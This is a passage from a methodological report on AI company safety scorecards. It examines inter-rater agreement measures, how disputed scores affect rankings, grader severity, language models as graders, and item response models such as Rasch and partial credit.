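κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of companies that got grade i from one scorer and grade j from the other, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that pair of grades, usually the distance between them or its square. So the usual version of kappa for ordered grades depends on distances that an ordinal scale doesn't define.

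Krippendorff's alpha is built the same way, as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Dₒ is the average squared distance between grades that different graders gave the same company, and Dₑ is the average squared distance between any two grades the panel gave. Alpha can handle more than two graders and missing grades, so it suits a panel like that of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The analyst chooses how to measure distance. The interval version uses the grades' numerical values, while the ordinal version measures the distance between two grades by how many grades the panel gave in that stretch of the scale. The ordinal version doesn't require converting letter grades to numbers, but like the Borda count, it turns frequencies into distances, so adding a company can change the distances between grades.

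The intraclass correlation divides the variance in the grades by its source:

ICC = V(companies) / [V(companies) + V(graders) + V(rest)]

V(companies) is the variance due to real differences between companies, V(graders) is the variance due to some graders being stricter than others, and V(rest) is all other variance, such as that from one grader favoring one company. For the average of k graders, the last two terms are divided by k. Because variances are averages of squared distances, this measure also assumes an interval scale.

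An invented example shows how much the distances between grades matter. Two graders rate the same nine companies, and each gives three Fs, three D-s and three Ds. They agree on seven companies and differ by one grade on the other two, with each grader giving the higher grade once. Both disagreements are between F and D- in the first case and between D- and D in the second.

| Measure | Values of F, D- and D | Disputes between F and D- | Disputes between D- and D |
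|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Not needed | 78% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | Not needed | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa (penalty = distance) | 0, 1, 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weighted kappa (penalty = distance) | 0, 0.7, 1.0 (FLI) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Not needed | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0, 0.7, 1.0 (FLI) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Intraclass correlation, one grader | 0, 1, 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
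| Intraclass correlation, one grader | 0, 0.7, 1.0 (FLI) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The two pairs of graders disagree equally often and always by one grade, but with FLI's values the second pair looks far more reliable than the first. A scorecard that reports one of these measures should therefore also report the values it used.

The intraclass correlation also rises when the companies differ more. If FLI's nine overall scores for summer 2026 are correct, and a single reviewer's scores scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.74 for all nine companies but only 0.30 for the top three (calculated here). A reviewer could easily tell Anthropic from Mistral but still not reliably tell Anthropic from OpenAI.

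### The published agreement rates

The best evidence comes from yes-or-no indicators. Any two grades that differ on these indicators differ by the same amount, so unweighted kappa is enough. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) had two researchers independently score every developer on every indicator, and reported both the agreement rate and kappa. The later editions and the White House study used the same procedure but reported only the agreement rate.

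| Study | Cells | Disputed | Agreement | Average score | Published kappa | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 37% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Transparency index 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 58% | None | 0.70 |
| Transparency index 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 41% | None | 0.78 |
| White House study | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | 53% | None | 0.51 |

The last column is this report's own estimate. It assumes that both scorers said yes at the same rate, p, equal to the final average score. They would then agree by chance in p² + (1 − p)² of the cells. For 2023, that is 0.37² + 0.63² = 0.534, and kappa is (0.852 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) = 0.68, close to the published 0.67.

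For the White House study, the expected agreement is 0.533² + 0.467² = 0.502, and kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51. The scorers' initial rates may have differed from each other and from the final average, but kappa must have been between about 0.46 and 0.54 regardless of how the disputes were resolved.

Wang and colleagues call their 75.6% "substantial agreement". In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch suggested "substantial" for a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 and "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60. By that convention, agreement in the White House study was moderate. The cut-offs are arbitrary, as Landis and Koch said, but the White House study's kappa is clearly lower than the transparency index's kappas.

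The estimate for 2025 is probably a little too high. The two scorers worked before the companies saw their results, and Wan and colleagues report that the companies' replies later raised scores by an average of 9.71 points. If the average score was about 31 before those replies, kappa was about 0.75, which is still the best of the four figures.

The White House study probably did worse because its questions were vaguer. Wang and colleagues say the ambiguous wording of the promises was a core source of disagreement. One indicator is whether a company takes steps to protect children. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues decided to credit companies for constructive steps even when other conduct contradicted them, but another scorer could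 reasonably have decided the opposite.

In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and more specific. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. These changes may explain the higher agreement, but the companies and many of the topics changed too.

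### What one disputed point can do to a ranking

In the White House study, the two scorers disagreed on 117 cells across sixteen companies, or about seven of the 30 cells for each company. OpenAI got 25 points and Anthropic 24. If the disagreements about a company go either way at random, the two scorers' totals for that company differ by about two points on average (calculated here), twice OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

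A simple model helps estimate which leads are safe. In this model, each company has seven disputed cells, a coin toss settles each one, and each company's published score is its average over many repetitions.

| Company | Points out of 30 | OpenAI's lead | Chance of a tie | Chance that OpenAI falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 | 1 | 18% | 21% |
| Google | 23 | 2 | 12% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 3 | 6% | 3% |
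| Amazon, Meta (each) | 20 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Apple | 4 | 21 | 0% | 0% |

On these assumptions, OpenAI would keep sole first place over Anthropic only about 60% of the time. It would still lead Apple even if every disputed cell went against OpenAI and in Apple's favour.

The coin tosses probably exaggerate the uncertainty. The scorers resolved disputes by rechecking the evidence, and many disputes were about what an indicator meant. If they applied a lenient reading of "protect children" to every company, both OpenAI and Anthropic could gain a point, leaving the gap between them unchanged. But the disputes may not have been spread evenly, and the rank of a company with fifteen disputed cells would be much less certain than the table shows.

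The transparency index has the same problem with close scores. In 2023, OpenAI finished one point ahead of Stability AI, but an average of about 15 cells per company were disputed. IBM's first place in 2025 is much more secure. It scored 95, while AI21 Labs, also among the top three, scored 66. IBM would still be ahead of AI21 Labs if all of the roughly 11 disputed cells for each company had been scored the other way.

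### What discussion repairs and what it hides

In all four studies, the researchers discussed each disputed cell until they agreed on a score. In the White House study, all the authors took part, not just the two scorers.

Discussion is a good way to correct oversights. Bommasani and colleagues found that disputes in the 2023 index generally arose because one researcher had missed relevant information or the two had read an indicator slightly differently. If one scorer has found a document that the other missed, they only need to look at it together. Averaging their scores to half a point would make no sense when the document clearly answers the question.

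Disagreement over what an indicator means is harder to resolve, because the document being graded doesn't settle it. The graders can discuss it and agree on a rule to apply to every company. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but another team might have chosen a different rule. A published "yes" doesn't show whether the graders agreed immediately or only after a long discussion.

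Differences in how graders read the same documents may well have caused more disputes than missed documents did. For the 2024 edition, companies reported on each indicator themselves, so the researchers no longer had to search for the information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, expected this to make scoring less subjective. The indicators and the standard for a yes stayed the same, yet agreement rose only from 85.2% to 85.3%. This is weak evidence, because the set of companies was different.

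The agreement rates also don't measure mistakes that both scorers made. If every cell has a right answer, at least one of the two White House scorers was wrong in each of the 117 disputed cells, so at least 12% of their 960 individual judgments were wrong (calculated here). Any cells in which both were wrong would raise that figure.

Two scorers who rely on the same incomplete evidence can agree on a "no" that a missing document would have changed. Wan and colleagues found gaps in the evidence when they tested an AI agent on gathering it for six companies. On average, the agent missed information that the human team had found on 8 indicators per company, but found information that the team had missed on 13. The test covered finding evidence, not scoring it, and people still had to check whether the agent's finds were relevant.

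Companies can correct some of these mistakes. In 2023, eight of the ten companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each, and their scores rose by an average of 1.25 points. In 2025, the average gain was 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Part of the 2025 gain came from new or clearer disclosures, so it doesn't measure the scorers' errors. Companies have no reason to contest a yes, so this check is much better at removing mistakes that hurt them than mistakes that help them.

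It is also uncertain how well people outside the project would agree with these scores. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on all four studies, and scorers who have designed an index together share a sense of what its indicators mean. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future editions might use scorers from outside the research team. The most informative test would be for a second team to score the same companies and reach its own consensus, because readers rely on the final scores rather than the first drafts.

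*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a panel at a global bank rated ten platforms for building AI agents from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The ranking by average score matched the panel's ranking from discussion. Ali and colleagues call this match reassuring but not independent, since the same people produced both rankings.

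### Scorecards without an agreement rate

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps individual grades for its AI Safety Index confidential, so nobody outside FLI can calculate how far the reviewers agreed. The average can be about the same whether all seven reviewers give a company a C or some give it an A and others an F. FLI could publish one alpha for each domain without revealing any reviewer's grades. Readers could then at least see whether the panel agreed more about governance than about existential safety.

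SaferAI publishes much more about its grades, but it doesn't publish an agreement rate. Its reviewers worked from a colleague's draft scores, and Stelling and colleagues say the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This process can catch errors and make the grading more consistent across companies, but we can't tell from it how far independent graders would agree. A reviewer who sees a draft score of 50% may accept it even if they probably wouldn't have chosen it themselves.

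Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree, especially when a framework is ambiguous. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company they rank third of twelve. There is no sign that this raised G42's grades, but a team with no connection to the company could check. SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so the team could grade the same passages on the seven-value scale without seeing the original scores, then compare the results.

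AI Lab Watch has no measure of inter-rater reliability because Stein-Perlman was its only grader. Grading the same evidence again some months later would have shown whether Stein-Perlman's grades were repeatable, but not whether anyone else would give the same ones.

Agreement among the bank's panel can't be measured because nobody kept the individual raters' scores. Ali and colleagues could calculate only how closely the nine dimensions moved together, which gave a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, this measure doesn't compare graders. Ali and colleagues think the high value points to a halo effect from good demonstrations. High consistency between domains is therefore no substitute for agreement between graders, and may even be a bad sign.

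### When strict or lenient graders are missing

Grader severity, a grader's tendency to give lower or higher grades than others, matters most when not everyone grades everything. Suppose three reviewers would give one company these grades if they all graded both its governance and its information sharing.

| Reviewer | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | C- (1.7) | D+ (1.3) |
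| Middling | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) |
| Lenient | B (3.0) | B- (2.7) |
| **Average of all three** | **2.33** | **2.00** |

All three reviewers think the company's governance is better than its information sharing, and governance has the higher average. If the lenient reviewer doesn't grade governance and the strict one doesn't grade information sharing, the average for governance falls to (1.7 + 2.3) / 2 = 2.00, and the average for information sharing rises to (2.0 + 2.7) / 2 = 2.35. Information sharing now has the higher average, although no reviewer has changed a grade and all three still think governance is better.

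Something like this could happen in the AI Safety Index, because FLI assigns domains to reviewers by expertise. Reviewers who specialise in existential risk, for example, may be the strictest judges of plans for dealing with it.

The larger the gap between two domains' average grades, the more their order can be trusted. With letter grades converted to FLI's numerical values, the nine companies average 0.40 for existential safety, 0.97 for governance and 0.99 for risk assessment (calculated here from the summer 2026 grades). For strictness alone to explain the gap between existential safety and governance, the existential safety reviewers would have to be stricter than the governance reviewers by about 0.57 on average, or nearly two letter steps. So large a difference is possible, but the finding that existential safety is the weakest domain is fairly secure. Governance and risk assessment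 differ by only 0.02, so a tiny difference in strictness could reverse their order.

A reviewer's strictness affects the ranking of companies less than it affects their averages, because a reviewer who is equally strict with every company lowers all the averages by the same amount. Strictness can still affect the ranking if a reviewer skips some companies, is stricter with some than with others, or can't go below an F for the weakest ones.

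At the bank, the number of raters seems to have differed by platform, judging by the decimals in the published averages, which fit three ratings for Glean, seven for Google's platform and ten for CrewAI's. Glean averaged 43.0 points out of 90 and CrewAI 41.6. With only three ratings, one unusually lenient rater could account for Glean's lead over CrewAI. But Google's 67.1 is so much higher than both that ordinary differences in how strictly people rate are unlikely to explain it.

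One simple remedy is to compare two domains using only the reviewers who graded both. In the invented panel, that leaves only the middling reviewer, who graded governance higher, at 2.3 to 2.0. This method discards most of the grades, though. Statistical models can instead estimate each grader's severity from the domains that graders have in common and adjust for it, but this requires the individual grades.

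### Language models as graders

Gaps in a panel are much easier to fill when the graders are language models, because each model can grade everything. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write data science projects and grade one another's work. Each grader scored and commented on 26 rubric items. All seven graded the first and final version of every project, so differences in the graders' severity could not distort the comparison between projects.

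The projects were very different from safety policies, but the format resembles SaferAI's, with many separate items, a score for each and written reasons. Alexander found that when the same model graded the same final project three times, its total scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. Models also scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other graders did. Both findings matter for any scorecard that uses models this way.

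Averaging several attempts by the same model would reduce the first problem but not the second. A model grading companies for a safety scorecard might also favour the company that made it. Alexander's study doesn't test this, since a model that prefers its own writing won't necessarily prefer its maker's policies. The risk has already arisen in practice, because Wan and colleagues built their evidence-gathering agent on Anthropic's model Claude and used it to investigate six companies, including Anthropic. They checked that the agent's findings were relevant and compared them with a human team's, which limits the risk. For grading, a scorecard's publishers could have models from several developers score every company, publish all the scores, and check whether each model ranks its own maker higher than the other models do.

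## Rasch and item response models

Most scorecards give every grade a fixed value and add up the values. An item response model treats each grade as evidence about a company's position on an unobserved trait, such as its commitment to safety. It also uses the grades to estimate how hard each indicator is to satisfy. Psychologists and examiners developed these models for tests. A scorecard has the same structure, with companies in place of test-takers and indicators in place of questions.

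Rasch and item response models show when a plain total puts companies in the right order. The same is true of an average, because the two are equivalent for this purpose, as *A model and its fit lie in the eye of the beholder* (Edelsbrunner, 2022) points out. Some supporters also claim that the models convert ordinal grades into interval-scale measurements, which would answer the main objection to averaging.

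### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. It covers yes-or-no indicators that differ only in difficulty. If a company's trait is θ and an indicator's difficulty is δ, the chance that the company satisfies the indicator is

P(yes) = exp(θ − δ) / [1 + exp(θ − δ)]

A company whose trait equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a yes. The chance is 73% if the trait is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. The difference θ − δ is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.

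In this model, the total score carries all the information about the trait. Suppose a company satisfies exactly one of two indicators, with difficulties δ₁ and δ₂. The chance that it was the first one is

exp(−δ₁) / [exp(−δ₁) + exp(−δ₂)]

The company's trait has dropped out of the formula, so once we know the total, we learn nothing more about the company from which indicator it satisfied. We learn only about the indicators. A hard indicator earns no more credit than an easy one because a company that satisfied only the hard one also failed the easy one, and in this model the surprising failure exactly offsets the surprising success.

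So if the Rasch model fits, ranking by total is justified. Conversely, Gerhard Fischer derived the Rasch formula from the requirement that the total should carry all the information, along with a few further assumptions, such as a single trait. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) describes his proof.

If all 30 indicators in the White House study by Wang and colleagues were equally difficult, with difficulty set to 0, a company's estimated trait would be the natural logarithm of the ratio of its yeses to its noes. For OpenAI this is ln(25/5) = 1.61, with a standard error of √[30 / (25 × 5)] = 0.49. The other figures below were calculated the same way from the published scores.

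| Company | Points out of 30 | Estimated trait | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 1.61 | 0.49 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| Google | 23 | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Amazon, Meta (each) | 20 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| IBM | 16 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Apple | 4 | −1.87 | 0.54 |

OpenAI leads Anthropic by 0.22, with a standard error of 0.67. If all trait values were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that OpenAI's trait is higher would be only about 63%. OpenAI's lead over Apple is nearly five times its standard error. This uncertainty reflects chance in the model, in which a company with the same trait could easily have satisfied one or two more or fewer indicators. It does not reflect disagreement between scorers.

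The indicators differ in difficulty. Every company except Apple says what its models should not be used for, while only Anthropic reports a programme for detecting insider threats. Accounting for this would change the companies' estimates but not their order. If half the indicators had a difficulty of −2 and the other half 2, OpenAI's estimate would be 2.73 and Anthropic's 2.45 (calculated here). Three indicators don't distinguish the companies, because all sixteen satisfied two of them and none satisfied the third. Without those three, OpenAI still leads by one point, with 23 of 27.

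### Indicators that reveal more than others

The assumption that indicators differ only in difficulty is a strong one. The two-parameter model drops it and gives each indicator a discrimination, a, which describes how sharply the indicator separates companies with more of the trait from those with less:

P(yes) = exp[a(θ − δ)] / {1 + exp[a(θ − δ)]}

A company's estimated trait now depends on a weighted total, in which each yes counts for its indicator's discrimination, a. This could change the leader in the White House study. Suppose every indicator except the insider threat one has a discrimination of 1. OpenAI's weighted total is then 25, and Anthropic's is 23 plus the discrimination of the insider threat indicator. Anthropic comes first if that discrimination is above 2, whatever the indicators' difficulties are.

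Differences of that size are common in tests of AI models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety tests. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every test, and statistical checks rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) rejects the Rasch model for the same reason. Both studies cover models' responses to prompts, so they don't show how much discrimination varies among indicators of company policy, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be equal there.

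Totals can still be useful when discrimination varies. In 1988 D. A. Grayson proved that companies with a higher total on yes-or-no indicators have a higher trait on average, under much weaker conditions than Rasch's. There must be a single trait, more of it must never make a yes less likely, and among companies with the same trait, a yes on one indicator must not make a yes on another more or less likely. Sijtsma and colleagues say that specialists in psychological measurement largely ignored this result.

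The qualification "on average" matters. Suppose half of all companies are strong (θ = 1) and half are weak (θ = −1), and a scorecard has three indicators of difficulty 0. Two have a discrimination of 1 and the third has a discrimination of 3. The chances below were calculated for this example.

| What we know about a company | Chance that it is strong |
|---|---|
| It satisfied two of the three indicators | 82% |
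| It satisfied one of the three | 18% |
| It satisfied only the two less revealing indicators | 27% |
| It satisfied only the most revealing indicator | 73% |

The first two rows are consistent with Grayson's theorem, but in the last two, a company with one point is probably stronger than a company with two. A reader who sees only the totals should guess that the company with the higher total is stronger. A reader who also sees the individual answers, and knows how informative each indicator is, can sometimes make a better guess.

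Using total scores raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy. Zwitser and Maris (2015), in *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, argue that someone judged by a total should get the same result as they would from their full pattern of answers. They propose a minimum condition, ordinal sufficiency, and outline how to test for it. This condition is less demanding than the Rasch model because it concerns only the order of the people tested.

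Some comparisons don't depend much on discrimination. In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied. Those two concern rewards for finding flaws in AI systems and the policy on keeping and deleting data. With known discriminations, OpenAI's estimated trait could be higher only if those two indicators together had more weight than all the indicators that Anthropic satisfied and OpenAI didn't.

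### Models for letter grades

Letter grades need a model with several steps instead of one. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) divides the common models into three groups. Cumulative models describe the chance of getting at least a given grade. Adjacent-category models describe the chance of getting one grade rather than the one just below it. Sequential models treat the grades as steps that a company must pass in order.

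The partial credit model is an adjacent-category model and the closest relative of the Rasch model. For a company that gets either grade j or grade j − 1 in domain i, the chance that it gets the higher one is

exp(θ − δᵢⱼ) / [1 + exp(θ − δᵢⱼ)]

where δᵢⱼ is the difficulty of that step in that domain. The rating scale model is a simpler version in which the steps have the same spacing in every domain, so that δᵢⱼ = δᵢ + τⱼ. The graded response model is cumulative. It gives the chance of grade j or better as

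exp[aᵢ(θ − λᵢⱼ)] / {1 + exp[aᵢ(θ − λᵢⱼ)]}

where aᵢ is the domain's discrimination and λᵢⱼ is the threshold for that grade.

In the partial credit model, the sufficient total is the number of steps a company has climbed across all domains, with an F counting as 0. The model estimates the difficulty of each step separately but assumes that every step is equally informative about the trait. FLI's grade-point values would suit a different version, in which the step from F to D- is more than twice as informative as the next one.

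The step totals from FLI's published letters for summer 2026 are 40 for Anthropic, 32 for OpenAI, 29 for Google DeepMind, 14 for Meta, 8 for Alibaba Cloud, 7 for Z.ai, 5 for xAI, 2 for DeepSeek and 1 for Mistral (calculated here). This order had to match the one from sorted dominance, because that order holds for any values assigned to the letters. The choice of model matters more for the winter 2025 edition, where equal steps left xAI and Z.ai tied.

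#### When the total gives the right order

Grayson's theorem covers only yes-or-no indicators. *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score* (Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues, 1997) examines ordered grades. In all the models it considers, a company with more of the trait has a higher expected total. But people who read a scorecard infer the trait from the total, and far fewer of the models guarantee that a higher total indicates more of the trait.

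| Model | What can differ between domains | Does a higher total always mean a higher expected trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Overall difficulty | Yes |
| Partial credit | Difficulty of each step | Yes |
| Generalised partial credit | Difficulty of each step, discrimination | No |
| Graded response | Thresholds, discrimination | No |

In the graded response model, people with a higher total score can be less likely to be above average on the trait, even when all indicators discriminate equally. Hemker and colleagues give an example with two indicators, each with four grades worth 0 to 3. People with a total of 2 have a 53.6% chance of being above average, but people with a total of 3 have only a 46.4% chance. This happens because nearly everyone gets either the lowest or the highest grade on the first indicator. A total of 3 usually means the top grade on the first indicator and the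 bottom grade on the second. A total of 2 usually means the bottom grade on the first and the second-best grade on the second, which is harder to achieve than the top grade on the first.

Hemker and colleagues admit that their counterexamples use extreme values. Van der Ark (2005), in *Stochastic Ordering Of the Latent Trait by the Sum Score*, used simulations to test how much this matters in practice and concluded that the total is still safe for ordering people under most of the models without a guarantee. *Polytomous Differential Item Functioning and Violations of Ordering* (2008) found that short tests and large differences in discrimination led to more violations under the graded response model, though not under the generalised partial credit model. The AI Safety Index has only six domains, so it counts as a short test.

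Researchers have since looked for conditions that are easier to meet. *An isotonic partial credit model for ordering subjects* shows that total scores still order people correctly under a more flexible version of the partial credit model. *A test for using the sum score to obtain a stochastic ordering* (2015) proposes a simple check of whether a dataset allows this ordering.

Another option is Mokken scale analysis, which checks whether developers with more of the trait tend to get better grades, without assuming a particular formula. *Module 45 Mokken scale Analysis* (Wind, 2017) recommends it when samples are too small for models like Rasch's and when users need only an order. A safety scorecard seems to fit both cases. But for letter grades, Mokken's basic model is the most general one that Hemker and colleagues studied, so it doesn't guarantee that a higher total means a higher expected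 trait. Passing the check would therefore support ranking developers by total, but wouldn't prove that the ranking is correct.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient graders

In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended the Rasch model to cover panels whose members differ in severity. In this many-facet model, the logarithm of the odds of grade k rather than grade k − 1 is

θ − δ − c − τₖ

where θ is the company's trait, δ is the difficulty of the domain, c is the grader's severity and τₖ is the difficulty of that step. A grader with a higher c is less likely to give the better grade to any company in any domain.

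The invented panel in which some reviewers skipped a domain shows how the adjustment works. For governance, the strict reviewer gave the company a C- and the middling reviewer a C+. For information sharing, the middling reviewer gave it a C and the lenient reviewer a B-. The middling reviewer's grade was therefore two letter steps above the strict reviewer's for governance and two below the lenient reviewer's for information sharing. Adding two steps to the strict grade and subtracting two from the lenient one gives a C+ for governance and a C for information sharing, so governance is ahead again, as it was when every reviewer graded every domain. The full model uses odds instead of letter steps but relies on the same kind of overlap between reviewers.

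Adjusting for reviewers' strictness is impossible unless the domains they grade overlap. If one group of reviewers graded only existential safety and another only governance, there would be no way to determine whether lower grades in one domain came from stricter grading or worse practice. FLI could avoid this by having at least a few reviewers grade both.

The model also assumes that a strict reviewer is equally strict everywhere. A reviewer who is hard on one company but generous to the rest doesn't fit the model, and neither does one who rarely gives anything but Cs. Software for the model can flag such reviewers, but a person still has to decide how to handle their grades.

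### The example of Varieties of Democracy

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has used item response models for years to combine expert grades. Thousands of experts answer questions about countries, such as how far the government censors the media, by choosing from a short list of ordered descriptions. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per country on each question.

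Its model goes further than Linacre's, because each expert has a separate threshold for every grade. If country c has trait z, the chance that expert r chooses grade k or lower is

Φ(γᵣₖ − βᵣz)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γᵣₖ is the expert's threshold and βᵣ describes how closely the expert's answers follow the trait. One expert may be reluctant to give the top grade and another reluctant to give the bottom one, and a single severity number couldn't represent both habits. An expert whose answers seem unrelated to everyone else's gets less weight.

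Most of V-Dem's experts know only one country well, so it needs a way to compare an expert on Norway with an expert on Nepal. Some experts, called bridging coders, also grade other countries. V-Dem also asks experts to grade anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone reads the same description, so if one expert gives it a 2 and another a 3, they probably use the scale differently.

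*IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) compared this approach with plain averages, using both V-Dem's data and simulated data with known true values. The item response models did better when experts differed in reliability and in how they used the scale, and they generally still performed well when experts didn't differ. These results make a good case for using the models in a project of V-Dem's size, but they don't show that the models would beat averages on a panel of seven.

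The vignettes would be the easiest for FLI to copy. It might describe an invented company that has outsiders test every model before release but has no rule for what happens if a test goes badly, and ask every reviewer for a letter grade. Grading ten such descriptions would take each reviewer an hour or two and would show whether one reviewer gives a C where another gives a D. FLI could publish the range of grades for each vignette without revealing anyone's grades for a real company.

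### Whether the estimates are on an interval scale

In *S. S. Stevens Revisited* (1997), Benjamin Wright, one of the Rasch model's best-known advocates, claimed that Rasch measurement builds an interval scale from qualitative observations. He thought Stevens had only classified numbers that people already used, whereas Rasch had found a way to construct better ones. He also considered a count of right answers only ordinal, because the things counted differ in size.

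The main argument for Wright's claim comes from conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. They showed that when two factors jointly produce a result, the order of the results alone can sometimes determine distances. The theory can be applied to a table with companies as rows, indicators as columns and the chance of a yes in each cell. If the order of these chances meets certain conditions, the companies and indicators can be given numbers on interval scales, such that the differences between company and indicator numbers reproduce that order. One condition is that a company with a better chance than another on one indicator has a better chance on all of them. Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer argued in 1979 that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement.

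The psychologist Joel Michell has objected that a well-fitting model doesn't show that the trait is quantitative. He also pointed out that, paradoxically, less error in the data would mean less information about the distances between companies and indicators, because the Rasch model infers those distances from how often chance disturbs their order. If chance played no part in companies' behaviour, each company would satisfy every indicator up to its own level and none beyond it, and the results would show only the order.

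A reasonable reply to the paradox is that noise can carry information about distance. For example, two runners who often swap places are probably closer in speed than two who never do. But this works only if the noise is equally large all along the scale, which the Rasch model assumes. Denny Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten defended the model in 2008 from the perspective of psychometrics, where it is a hypothesis about how an unobserved trait produces answers. On that view, the equal intervals are part of the hypothesis and are only as credible as the rest of it.

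A further difficulty is that different scales can fit the same data equally well. If u = exp(θ) and d = exp(δ), the Rasch formula becomes P(yes) = u / (u + d), which gives the same probabilities. For the White House study with equal difficulties, u is the odds of a yes, so u is 5 for OpenAI and 4 for Anthropic.

| Comparison | Gap in log-odds (θ) | Gap in odds (u) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's lead over Anthropic | 0.22 | 1.00 |
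| Meta's lead over IBM | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Meta's lead is larger on one scale and OpenAI's is larger on the other (calculated here), and no amount of data could show which scale is right. Wright knew that taking exponentials turns an interval scale into this other form, and thought the distinction had no mathematical importance. But it matters when comparing the sizes of two gaps in safety. Log-odds are convenient because they make the difference between two companies the same on every indicator, but that is not evidence that equal differences in log-odds are equal amounts of safety.

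### The dispute over total scores

Psychometricians have recently argued about whether researchers should use simple totals at all. Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf started the latest round of this debate in 2020. *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement* (Widaman and Revelle, 2022) summarises their argument that anyone who adds up scores implicitly adopts a very restrictive model of the trait, often without realising it, and that the results may be biased compared with scores from a model that estimates a weight for each item.

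Widaman and Revelle strongly reject the first claim and consider the second overblown. They point out that estimated weights depend on the sample, so two studies may score the same questionnaire differently, whereas totals mean the same thing in both. They also cite an old result by the statistician Samuel Wilks that, as the number of items grows, weighted and unweighted totals become almost interchangeable for predicting other variables. This result is more reassuring for a transparency index with 100 indicators than for an average of six domains.

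Sample-specific weights would be a particular problem for a scorecard. If FLI estimated new weights for each edition, a company's score could fall because other companies had changed, even if its own grades stayed the same. Totals avoid this problem, but they can still shift when the indicators change.

Sijtsma and colleagues defend totals on different grounds. They accept item response models and use results like Grayson's to show that these models justify totals, at least for ranking people. They also argue that totals ultimately get their value from predicting events and behaviour that matter in practice. In *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) later added that different methods often give similar results, and that when they don't, the cause may be the lack of a clear theory of the attribute.

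Their defence supports ranking companies by total score if the indicators reflect a single trait, but it doesn't support comparing the sizes of the gaps between companies. The appeal to prediction doesn't help yet, because nobody has shown that safety grades predict incidents. The remark about missing theories applies to AI safety, since the makers of the scorecards don't agree on what a safe company is.

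### Too few companies and too many Fs

No one seems to have published an item response model of ratings of AI companies, probably partly because there are so few companies. FLI's letter scale has 12 steps, so with six domains the partial credit model would need 72 step difficulties, more than the 54 grades in the published table. The rating scale model has fewer parameters, but even if it covered only the letters the panel used in summer 2026, it would have to estimate 22 parameters from those 54 grades (calculated here).

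The reviewers' individual grades would help. If all seven reviewers had graded every company in every domain, there would be 378 grades, and a many-facet model would need to estimate only 28 parameters. FLI could fit such a model itself and publish each company's estimate with its uncertainty. A V-Dem-style model with separate thresholds for each reviewer would be too ambitious, because it would need up to 84 thresholds. Even with the individual grades, estimates of how domains differ would still rest on only nine companies.

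Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that when an item perfectly separates stronger from weaker respondents, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. The White House study has two such indicators, sharing information with government and testing for all the listed risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest totals, satisfied them.

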